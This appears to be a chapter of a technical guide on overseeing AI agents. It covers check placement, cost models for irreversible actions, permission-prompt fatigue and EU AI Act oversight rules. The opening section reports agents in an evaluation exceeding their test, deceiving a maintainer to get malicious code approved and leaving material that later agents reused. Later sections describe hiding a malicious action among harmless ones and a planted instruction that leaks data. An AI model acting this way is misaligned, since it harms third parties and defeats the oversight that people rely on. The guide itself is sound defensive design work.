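Detection can take days even in an organization that specializes in testing dangerous abilities. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a hacking challenge for agents on a simulated network 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organizations on the internet.

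AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used deception to get it approved. The investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. T_stop was therefore under an hour, but some of the actions may have gone unnoticed for days.

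General security monitoring raised the alert. AISI acknowledges that dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner. The worst attempt was stopped by someone outside the institute, a maintainer of the open-source project who caught the malicious code and refused to approve it. In several cases, according to the report, only human vigilance prevented the agent from succeeding.

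Ending the runs didn't remove what the agents had left in public. One agent had posted messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI had to work with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove this material and notify the people affected. It also searched the transcripts of all 122 runs for similar incidents, using automated scans and expert reading. A team that halts an agent should take both steps, because other runs may already have used that agent's output.

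The incident can't show how often agents would overstep in ordinary use, because the conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, although agents overstepped in runs with correct instructions too. AISI is now tightening controls on which parts of the internet agents can reach and adding monitoring that can block actions during an evaluation.

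## Choose where each check goes

AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert, but the agents had already posted material publicly. An earlier check might have stopped those posts, but it would have had less evidence to use. Where a check belongs depends on whether the harm can be detected before the action runs and whether it can be undone afterward.

### Four cases

| | Somebody can undo the action | Nobody can undo the action |
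|---|---|---|
| The deciding facts exist beforehand | Check first if that is cheap; otherwise run the action, inspect it and repair mistakes (changing a phone number) | Block the action unless its preconditions hold (refunding a charge) |
| The deciding facts appear only afterwards | Run the action on a private copy or with a tested undo, then commit or roll back (merging two accounts) | Hold the action, shrink it, substitute a less binding one, or don't delegate it (emailing 400 customers) |

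*Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for checking actions before they are executed, because an agent can retry or correct a refused request, while a wrong action that goes through silently may go unnoticed. The argument assumes that the agent makes honest mistakes, and it holds only if the action can wait.

Even reversible actions may need a check before they run. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent whose clicks, keystrokes and commands are all checked first, because the system may have no component that could undo a mistake. A team that has tested its undo can be less strict.

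*Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes checks run after a task as useful for audits and learning but unable to prevent harm. That limit applies only when the effects are already live, so a check run after a merge on a private copy can still prevent harm.

A designer can often change an action so that its safety is easier to judge. *Look Before You Leap* gives the example of the edit "insert after line 12". If someone has added a line above line 12 since the agent read the file, the text goes in the wrong place, and nothing in the request reveals the mistake. If the tool also required the agent to quote the current line 12, the harness could check the quote against the file before making the edit. Similarly, an outbox holds emails so that they can be checked before they are sent.

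### When a later check does less damage

A check after execution would catch some harmful actions that a check before execution would miss. To compare the two, let m_b be the miss rate of the check before execution, m_a the miss rate of the check after it, and u the residual loss as a share of the original harm.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 harmful actions that would each do $100 of damage. With m_b at 20%, the earlier check lets 20 run, which costs $2,000. With the later check, all 100 run. If m_a is 5%, five go unnoticed and cost $500. The team repairs the other 95, and if each repair leaves 10% of the damage, the remaining damage costs another $950. The total is $1,450, so the later check is better. If each repair left 30% of the damage, the total would be $3,350 and the earlier check would be better.

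In general, the later check does less damage when

m_a + (1 − m_a)u < m_b

which is the same as

u < (m_b − m_a) / (1 − m_a)

For miss rates of 20% and 5%, the threshold is 0.15 / 0.95, or about 16%. The number of harmful actions and the damage from each one cancel out.

Under this rule, a later check is rarely the better choice. It is never better if it misses as many harmful actions as the earlier check, however good the repair. If a repair leaves half the damage and the later check misses 5% of harmful actions, relying on the later check makes sense only if the earlier one would miss more than 52.5%.

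Because repairs get harder with time, the designer should estimate u for the moment when somebody will actually notice the mistake.

### Count the false stops too

So far the comparison leaves out false stops and the cost of the checks themselves. Let p be the share of actions that are harmful, H the damage from each one, f the share of harmless actions that a check stops, s the cost of a false stop and r the cost of checking one action. The expected cost per action is then:

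- With a check before: pH·m_b + (1 − p)f_b·s_b + r_b
- With a check after: pH[m_a + (1 − m_a)u] + (1 − p)f_a·s_a + r_a

Suppose 20 of the 400 merges are wrong and each would do $500 of damage. With the same miss rates and a u of 10%, the wrong merges cost $2,000 under the earlier check and $1,450 under the later one. Suppose also that the earlier check blocks 19 of the 380 correct merges, which cost $10 each to review again, and the later check needlessly undoes 38, which cost $30 each. The total is then $2,190 for the earlier check and $2,590 for the later one, so the earlier check is cheaper.

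Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows this trade-off in a real product. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flagged. Adding the second stage reduced the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

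Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage reduces the total harm only if a miss is less than about 780 times as harmful as a false stop. Anthropic describes the harm from a false stop as a single retry. The second stage is worth using when a mistake would affect only a scratch folder, but the cautious first stage would be better on its own for a command that could delete a production database.

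### Two checks can miss the same cases

A team can check both before and after execution. If the two checks miss independently, the fraction of the original harm that remains is m_b[m_a + (1 − m_a)u]. With the figures above and a u of 10%, that is 2.9%, compared with 20% for the earlier check alone and 14.5% for the later one alone.

Misses are rarely independent, because an action that looks harmless to one reviewer often looks harmless to the next. In the worst case, the earlier check misses everything the later one misses. The remaining damage is then 5% + 15% × 10%, or 6.5%. The two checks together still do better than either alone, but they let through more than twice as much damage as they would if their misses were independent.

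Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measures how often two checks miss the same commands. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one dangerous command during a coding session, and Anthropic ran its classifier on the same commands. The classifier blocked 937 and the testers blocked 143, or 13.6%. Of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, the testers caught six, or about 5%. If the two checks' misses were independent, the testers would have caught about 16. Both checks came before execution, but a check before execution and a check after it can also miss the same actions.

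The best second check uses evidence that the first one didn't have, such as a complaint from the son whose account the agent merged with his father's.

A team should test its later check on the harmful actions that the earlier check let through. A general test set will understate the later check's miss rate, because it includes easy cases that the earlier check would have stopped.

### How little a clean test proves

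All these calculations need miss rates, which teams seldom know well. Suppose a check catches all 300 harmful actions in a test. Its miss rate could still be near 1%, because a check that misses 1% of such actions would get a perfect score about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate after a test without misses is 3 divided by the number of harmful actions tested, so it takes about 3,000 harmful actions with no misses to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

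Harmless test actions don't count towards that number, because they contain no harm for a check to miss. Three hundred versions of the same father-and-son mix-up don't count either, because they mostly test a single mistake.

Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The same classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In later tests with synthetic attacks, improvements to auto mode reduced its miss rate from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns against treating that 7% as the rate for real use. So a product can have several correct miss rates, each for a different kind of danger.

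This uncertainty makes the threshold uncertain too. If the later check misses 5% and the earlier one misses between 9% and 30%, the threshold for u is between about 4% and 26%. If a repair left 10% of the damage, the team couldn't tell which check was better.

Many decisions don't need precise miss rates. When discarding a bad merge from a private copy takes almost no effort, the later check is the better choice if it is at all more accurate. If an email can't be recalled, a check after sending can't replace one before it. Precise miss rates matter most for actions that are partly repairable, such as refunds, so a team should focus its testing there.

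### Hold an action while there is something to learn

The hardest actions are those whose harm nobody can foresee or undo. The harness can at least postpone them. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why postponing is valuable in itself when they analyzed whether to develop wild land. Development is final, but a decision to preserve the land can be changed next year, when people may know more. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

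Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 200 with probability 0.1. Acting now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so it is better to do nothing and get 0. If the agent can first wait and learn which case holds, and waiting loses 1, then it acts only in the good case and the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses the value of waiting as

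E[max(act, don't act)] − max(E[act], E[don't act])

The first term is the expected result of choosing after the facts are known, and the second is the result of choosing now. In the example, the difference is 9 − 0 = 9, or 8 after subtracting 1 for waiting. Fisher points out that this value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

Waiting can be right even when acting now looks profitable. If the chance of the bad case is only 2%, acting now has an expected value of 5.8, but waiting is worth 8.8. Waiting is better whenever the chance of the bad case is above 0.5%, because the expected loss it avoids is then greater than 1. An agent that went ahead whenever the expected value of acting now was positive would do so at any chance below about 4.8%, so it would act too soon between 0.5% and 4.8%. *Metis AI* (2026) warns that most AI systems have this bias because they treat an irreversible decision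 as a one-time calculation.

Holding an action is valuable only because the company can learn more before deciding whether to proceed. If the company detects the bad case only 60% of the time during the wait, the expected value in the first example drops from 8 to 0, which is no better than canceling the action. Before holding an action, the designer should therefore specify what evidence will arrive and when.

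The example is also a simple yes-or-no choice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails under some assumptions about how people weigh present benefits against future ones.

### When waiting does harm

Hempel and colleagues cite Arrow and Fisher in support of holding doubtful effects, but only while holding them costs nothing. During an outage, waiting costs money. Suppose a failed database costs a shop $100 a minute. An agent can switch to a backup copy immediately, but there is a 5% chance that the copy is out of date and the switch permanently loses $10,000 of orders. Switching immediately therefore has an expected loss of $500. Checking the copy first costs $100 a minute. If the copy turns out to be out of date, the engineers need another 20 minutes to repair the main database, which adds $100 to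 the expected loss. The check is therefore worth making only if it takes less than four minutes.

Failing to act can be as irreversible as acting. If a thief is emptying a customer's account, any transfers that go through while the agent waits for proof may be impossible to recover. If sensors suggest a gas leak, delaying the alarm until somebody confirms the leak could lead to deaths. The OECD makes a similar point about cost-benefit analysis, where forgone benefits and money spent may both be unrecoverable.

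The best response to urgency is often a quick action that somebody can reverse. The agent can freeze the account for an hour and leave the decision to close it for later. The freeze stops a thief, though it locks out an honest customer if the suspicion is wrong. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) formalizes this idea mathematically by separating actions that will still be available later from those that expire. If the expected gain from new information is at least as large as the loss from waiting, only the expiring actions need a decision now.

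Delays also add up over a long task. Hempel and colleagues point out that a reviewer's approval in KAIROS covers only one effect, so a later effect that uses the same untrusted value has to wait for another approval. A designer can reduce these delays by having the reviewer approve a value once, for example by confirming a new supplier's address before the first of ten orders.

The designer must also decide what happens if no evidence arrives before a hold runs out. An unsent marketing email can expire. A refund the company has promised within ten days needs a result by the ninth day.

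### Shrink the action

If only the action itself can provide the evidence, the agent can carry out a small part of it first. Sending 20 of the 400 emails limits the damage from a bad message to 20 customers, and their complaints may arrive in time to correct the rest.

A small batch reliably reveals only common problems. If one recipient in ten would complain, the chance of at least one complaint from a batch of 20 is about 88%, but if only one in 100 would complain, the chance falls to about 18%. The company should therefore include the customers most likely to have a problem in the first batch, such as those who share a surname and address with another customer, instead of choosing the batch at random.

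The company also has to wait long enough for people to respond. If the agent sends the other 380 emails five minutes later, most of the first 20 customers won't have opened theirs.

### Substitute a less binding action

An agent can do most of the work of an email by drafting it without sending it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* builds a safeguard on such substitutes, which it calls safe defaults. For each action, the designer chooses the least binding substitute that serves the same intent. For example, the agent prepares a payment for approval instead of paying an invoice, or records a simulated trade instead of carrying out a real one. The designer fixes the choice in advance so that nobody can later pick whichever default makes an action look cheap.

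Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, turns this into a working system with seven classes of action:

| Class | What happens if the system doesn't release the action |
|---|---|
| Reading, adding records, payments up to a cap | These run directly |
| Changing records | The system records a preview of the change |
| Deleting for good | The system logs the proposed deletion |
| Payments above the cap | A draft goes to a person for approval |
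| Commitments to outsiders, including emails | A person takes over |

The system releases actions against a fixed risk budget. For each action, it takes the estimated risk of running it, subtracts the risk of its safe default, and adds a safety margin. It deducts this amount from the budget when it releases the action. If each email used $2 of a $100 budget, 50 emails would go out and the other 350 would wait for a person. The total risk of the released actions stays within the budget as long as the estimated amounts are high enough.

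Chen tested the idea in a simulation of five customer-service cases. Without a gate, the average loss was $302. A fixed limit on individual actions allowed 75% of the agent's consequential actions, by weight, and the loss was still $287. With a budget of 700 units, the system allowed 77% and the loss was $147. With a budget of 100 units or less, it allowed 20% and the loss was $13.

The simulation also added a penalty for refusing legitimate requests, since otherwise the best gate would block everything. The loss was still lowest when the system released the least, which suggests that the penalty was small compared with the cost of fraud. A company that loses customers after every refusal would get a different result, so the comparison between the two gates is more useful than the dollar amounts.

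A budget also limits total risk without checks on whether any particular action is right. In replays of 360 database tasks, raising the budget from 6,250 to 6,500 units increased the average loss from $227 to $947, because the larger budget was enough to allow deleting a table.

In the invented task, a $100 cap on payments would let all 400 refunds run directly, because each is only $50. Chen requires the system to treat a payment that the agent has split into smaller ones as a single exposure. But these refunds go to different customers, so the company would have to state that they count as one batch.

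*Foundations* doesn't claim that penalizing risky actions improves an agent's results overall. One reason is that some actions have no safer substitute, so the agent refuses to act. For example, if a customer needs to hear within the hour that her account is under attack, drafting a message without sending it doesn't help her.

The company shouldn't delegate an action to an agent if no useful evidence will arrive in time, even a small version is too dangerous, and no substitute serves the purpose. Accepting a legal settlement on the company's behalf is an example. A person who takes over may know no more about the outcome than the agent did, but they can call the other side and have the authority to accept the risk.

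### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025) offers a simpler way to decide how much monitoring an agent needs. The amount depends on the stakes of the agent's actions, how easily they can be reversed, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping memories between sessions.

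These factors correspond roughly to the terms in the cost comparison. Stakes are H, and reversibility determines u. Affordances affect both p and the miss rates, because an agent with more freedom can fail in more ways and its failures are harder to spot.

Higher stakes favor whichever check leaves less of the harm in place, even if it runs later. In the merge example, false stops made the earlier check cheaper when each wrong merge cost $500. If each cost $5,000, the later check would be cheaper, at $15,640 in total compared with $20,190 for the earlier one. This holds only if the repair works as well for a $5,000 mistake as for a $500 one.

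The framework has no separate factor for whether anyone can foresee the harm. In a later article, Srikumar, the report's lead author, argues that constraints depend on designers predicting failures, and that monitoring is for the failures they can't predict. The report recommends controls before, during and across an agent's steps, but warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

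Its examples of reversibility are also broad. It lists actions through outside services "with conditional reversibility" as reversible, and the PocketOS deletion went through an outside service. Designers can use the three factors to decide which agents to examine first, but they need to grade each call to decide where its check goes.

Measuring a later check also requires records of what the agent did. According to *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, a report from Partnership on AI, current agent frameworks don't consistently produce the records that companies need.

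### The four steps of the invented task

| Step | Check before | Check after | What to do about the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge accounts | Both accounts belong to one person | The merged account has the right orders | Inspect the merges on a private copy |
| Refund charges | The ledger shows a double charge and no refund or open dispute | The provider's list matches the approved list | Limit the total, and accept a few double refunds |
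| Email customers | The text, recipient and refund are right | Replies to the first 20 emails | Hold the other 380 for two days |
| Delete old volume | No known program or outside firm uses it | Nothing fails while access is blocked | Block access first, and delete later |

The merges need both checks because each catches a different mistake. Discarding a bad merge on a private copy takes almost no effort, so the later check is the better choice for missing orders under the threshold rule. But it would miss nearly every merge of two different people, because the combined orders of a father and son look like those of one customer. The team should therefore estimate miss rates for each kind of mistake rather than for the whole action.

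Under the threshold rule, the company should use the earlier check for refunds. In the example where nine of 12 wrongly refunded customers paid again, the company lost a quarter of the money, which is above the 16% threshold. If four of the 400 customers later get a second refund from their banks, the company loses $200. It should accept that loss, because avoiding it would mean holding every refund for a month and breaking the promise to pay within ten days.

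The emails need a careful check before they are sent, and the small first batch is meant to catch problems that reading them doesn't reveal, such as a sentence that many customers misunderstand. The two-day hold has little downside, since the customers already have their money.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that something still needs the old volume's records, and that losing them would then cost $20,000. The expected loss is $200. Keeping the volume for another three months costs $90 at $30 a month, so waiting is worthwhile if those months are likely to reveal the need. Blocking access during the wait helps reveal it, because a forgotten program will fail while an employee can still restore its access within minutes. Catching a tax report that runs only in January could take a full year and cost $360, which is more than the expected loss. The company could instead copy the records to cheaper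 archive storage before the agent deletes the volume.

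## Decide what a person must approve, and when

Some checks need an answer from a person. If a date of birth is missing, an employee has to decide whether two accounts belong to the same customer. Someone also has to approve the email text and the deletion. The expected-cost comparison applies to these checks as it does to software checks, but people get tired, so each extra question can make their other answers worse.

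### How people answer permission prompts

In its first account of auto mode, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Most prompts concern routine commands, so these rates don't prove that people are careless. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence because it counted only clearly dangerous commands. The testers blocked about 17% of these early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

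Fatigue may explain that drop, but the testers approved five out of six dangerous commands even while they were fresh. They weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result in the announcement that made automatic review the default, so it had a stake in how the comparison turned out.

Independent research also finds weak scrutiny of permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners. Only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are in such surveys, so the real figures may be worse.

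In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action took 142 seconds in total, about eight seconds per action, and still allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. About a third let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do.

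According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information to decide. These reports aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often either problem leads to damage.

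### A reviewer with limited attention

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who gets tired. The chance r that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on the number of requests so far, ℓ, and on a capacity C:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th on. Over 400 refund prompts, the reviewer catches about 29% on average.

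In the simulation, asking this reviewer about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Asking about 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, because the reviewer had more attention left for each request. An attacker can exploit this limited attention by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. When 50 harmless actions came first, a policy that asked about nearly everything let the malicious one through 40% of the time.

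These results follow from the assumed curve, which Turan didn't fit to real people. Anthropic's testers also got worse as prompts accumulated, but they started at 17% instead of 100%. In Yan's study, a model handled eight harmless actions automatically and asked people about the other ten. They blocked 54% of the excess actions, compared with 60% for people who decided on all 18. The day may have been too short for fatigue to matter, but the result doesn't support the idea that fewer prompts are enough to make people careful.

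### Four times to ask

| When the person decides | What they see | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every call | One command or request | About 8 to 39 seconds per call in the studies here | They approve out of habit and miss how calls combine |
| Before calls that nobody can undo | The same, but less often | The same per call | Calls with the wrong grade go through unseen |
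| After the agent has staged its work | The combined result | One longer session | They feel pressure to accept finished work |
| After release | Real effects and complaints | Spread over days | The harm may already have happened |

Requiring approval only for irreversible calls removes most prompts for a typical agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, which would mean about eight prompts per 1,000 calls. The figure is rough because Claude classified the calls and often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

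The average is a poor guide to an agent whose job is to pay people and write to them. In the invented task, 801 of the 2,001 calls are refunds, emails or the deletion, none of which the agent can undo itself. Requiring approval for each of them would still produce 801 prompts.

A classifier can further reduce the number of calls a person must review by passing on only the doubtful ones. In auto mode, Claude Code first tells the agent why it blocked an action, then asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Cursor's coding tool uses a similar process. Its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. A low number of interruptions doesn't show how many dangerous actions a classifier missed, and Anthropic's missed 17% of the 52 real cases described earlier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes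 changes to production systems themselves.

People who review finished work also seem to become less strict over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient towards everyone. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

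Some users watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong, instead of approving each action. Anthropic's autonomy study found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Watching can work when an agent spends an hour editing unreleased code. It wouldn't have saved the PocketOS database, because a single call deleted it.

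### What an approval should show

An approval prompt can describe a call accurately and still omit what a person needs to know to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name in the request all look fine.

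The researchers had 80 volunteers decide on 12 requests each, using one of four displays:

| Display | Median time | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact details of the call | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% |

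Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two displays could be due to chance. When the harm depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each display. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the participants had more reason to stay alert than a manager who sees one bad refund in 30.

For the deletion in the invented task, a useful request might look like this:

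```
Delete storage volume "customers-old"

Instruction   "Delete the old storage volume" (the manager)
Effect        removes 1 volume and its backups
Evidence      no failed access since we blocked it 90 days ago
Not checked   the tax report that runs every January
Undo          an administrator can restore it for 48 hours
Valid         once, until 5 p.m. today
Cancelled if  the volume changes or any program tries to read it
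```

The harness should fill in these lines from its own records, not from what the agent reports. A request for approval to send something must also name the recipient.

Naming the exact action also prevents disputes about what somebody agreed to. In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated the user's consent as broader than it was. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

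A refusal also needs a clear scope. If the manager rejects the refund for account 305, it must be clear whether the agent should skip that customer or stop all refunds. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out an approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may have approved out of fatigue.

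People often hesitate to commit to standing rules that would spare them repeated questions. One group in Yan's study set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excess actions that came back to them. Their overall block rate for these actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people with no rules. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, and the study doesn't establish why they approved so much. A company can avoid part of the problem by having someone set firm limits in advance, such as the $20,000 total for refunds.

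### 400 prompts or one batch

Suppose 12 of the 400 proposed refunds are wrong, and the harness asks the manager about each refund separately. At 16.3 seconds per prompt, the manager needs about an hour and 49 minutes. A manager who catches mistakes at the same rate as the testers caught dangerous commands (17% in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that) will catch fewer than one of the 12 on average. With the best display in the study by Hossain and colleagues, the manager might catch nine, but would need about three hours and 40 minutes. Neither study involved refunds, so these figures only indicate a plausible range.

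Now suppose the harness holds all 400 refunds and checks each one against the ledger. It finds that the total is $20,000, that every customer paid twice, and that nobody has had a refund. It also finds 18 pairs of accounts with a missing date of birth. The manager reads the totals, investigates those 18 pairs and looks at 40 of the other 382 refunds, chosen at random:

| Part of the review | Time |
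|---|---|
| Totals and the list of checks | 5 minutes |
| 18 doubtful pairs, at two minutes each | 36 minutes |
| 40 random refunds, at 33 seconds each | 22 minutes |
| Total | 63 minutes |

If 10 of the 12 wrong refunds are among the doubtful pairs, a careful manager can find all 10. The manager's answers also determine whether to merge those accounts.

The random sample has only about a 20% chance of including either of the other two wrong refunds, because a small sample reliably reveals only common faults. Even if the sample contains no errors, there could still be up to about 26 wrong refunds, or $1,300, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the company can't accept that loss, it needs a larger sample or a better automatic check.

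Batch approval also means that one careless click can release all 400 refunds. The manager should be able to remove the ten wrong ones and release the rest. If rejecting one refund means rejecting them all, the manager will be tempted to approve the whole batch.

The company should also test whether its reviewers are paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors, rotating reviewers and auditing past decisions. It also recommends watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. The harness could add a fake refund with an obvious mistake to each batch, as long as approving it doesn't send any money.

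### Early and late approval

Asking for a person's decision before the agent starts can prevent a task that shouldn't be done at all. For example, the manager may know that the company's lawyers have told staff not to alter customer records during a dispute, but the agent may not. The staged merges wouldn't reveal that instruction, even if every merge were correct, and the work of preparing them would be wasted.

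Some harms also happen before there is anything to stage. If the model runs on an outside provider's servers, customers' private notes leave the company as soon as the agent reads them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Anyone who feels that way has to be asked before the agent starts reading.

People also seem more willing to challenge a plan than a single command. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably requests for a different approach, unrelated to safety. In another analysis of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Reviewing a plan therefore involves the kind of decision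 people already tend to make.

A reviewer who decides late can draw on much more evidence. The manager can't tell from the plan that 18 dates of birth are missing, or that a merged account has lost an order. The maintainer who stopped the malicious code in the AI Security Institute incident was also looking at a finished change. But by the time the reviewer sees a problem, somebody has already paid for the work and perhaps promised it to a customer.

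Leaving every confirmation to the end can also waste time, because an early mistake can spoil every later step, and finding it sooner leaves less to redo. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. They finished 13.5% faster when they confirmed at chosen points during the task than when they confirmed only at the end, and 81% preferred confirming during the task. The study measured time and preference, so it doesn't show that the extra confirmations prevented harm.

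In the invented task, the manager should approve the plan before the agent reads any customer data, then review the staged merges and held refunds together. The email text needs approval before the first 20 messages go out. The deletion needs separate approval months later, after the trial period in which access is blocked.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require human oversight for some AI systems, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The requirement is in Article 14, which covers AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, whether or not they are agents (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). Stand-alone systems in this class include those used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. An agent that merges duplicate accounts probably falls outside these categories, but one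 that decides who may pay in installments might fall within them.

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too readily
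- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each confirm it. The two-person requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

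None of these requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act in July. The requirements will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028 (Council of the EU, *Timeline*).

The right to reverse an output is of little use once an email has gone out or somebody has lost a job offer. For decisions like these, a designer has to let the person override the system before the commit point. If a stop button cuts off the refund agent between making a payment and recording it, somebody has to work out whether the customer has the money. A safer stop button would let the current refund finish, record the result and cancel everything still in the outbox.
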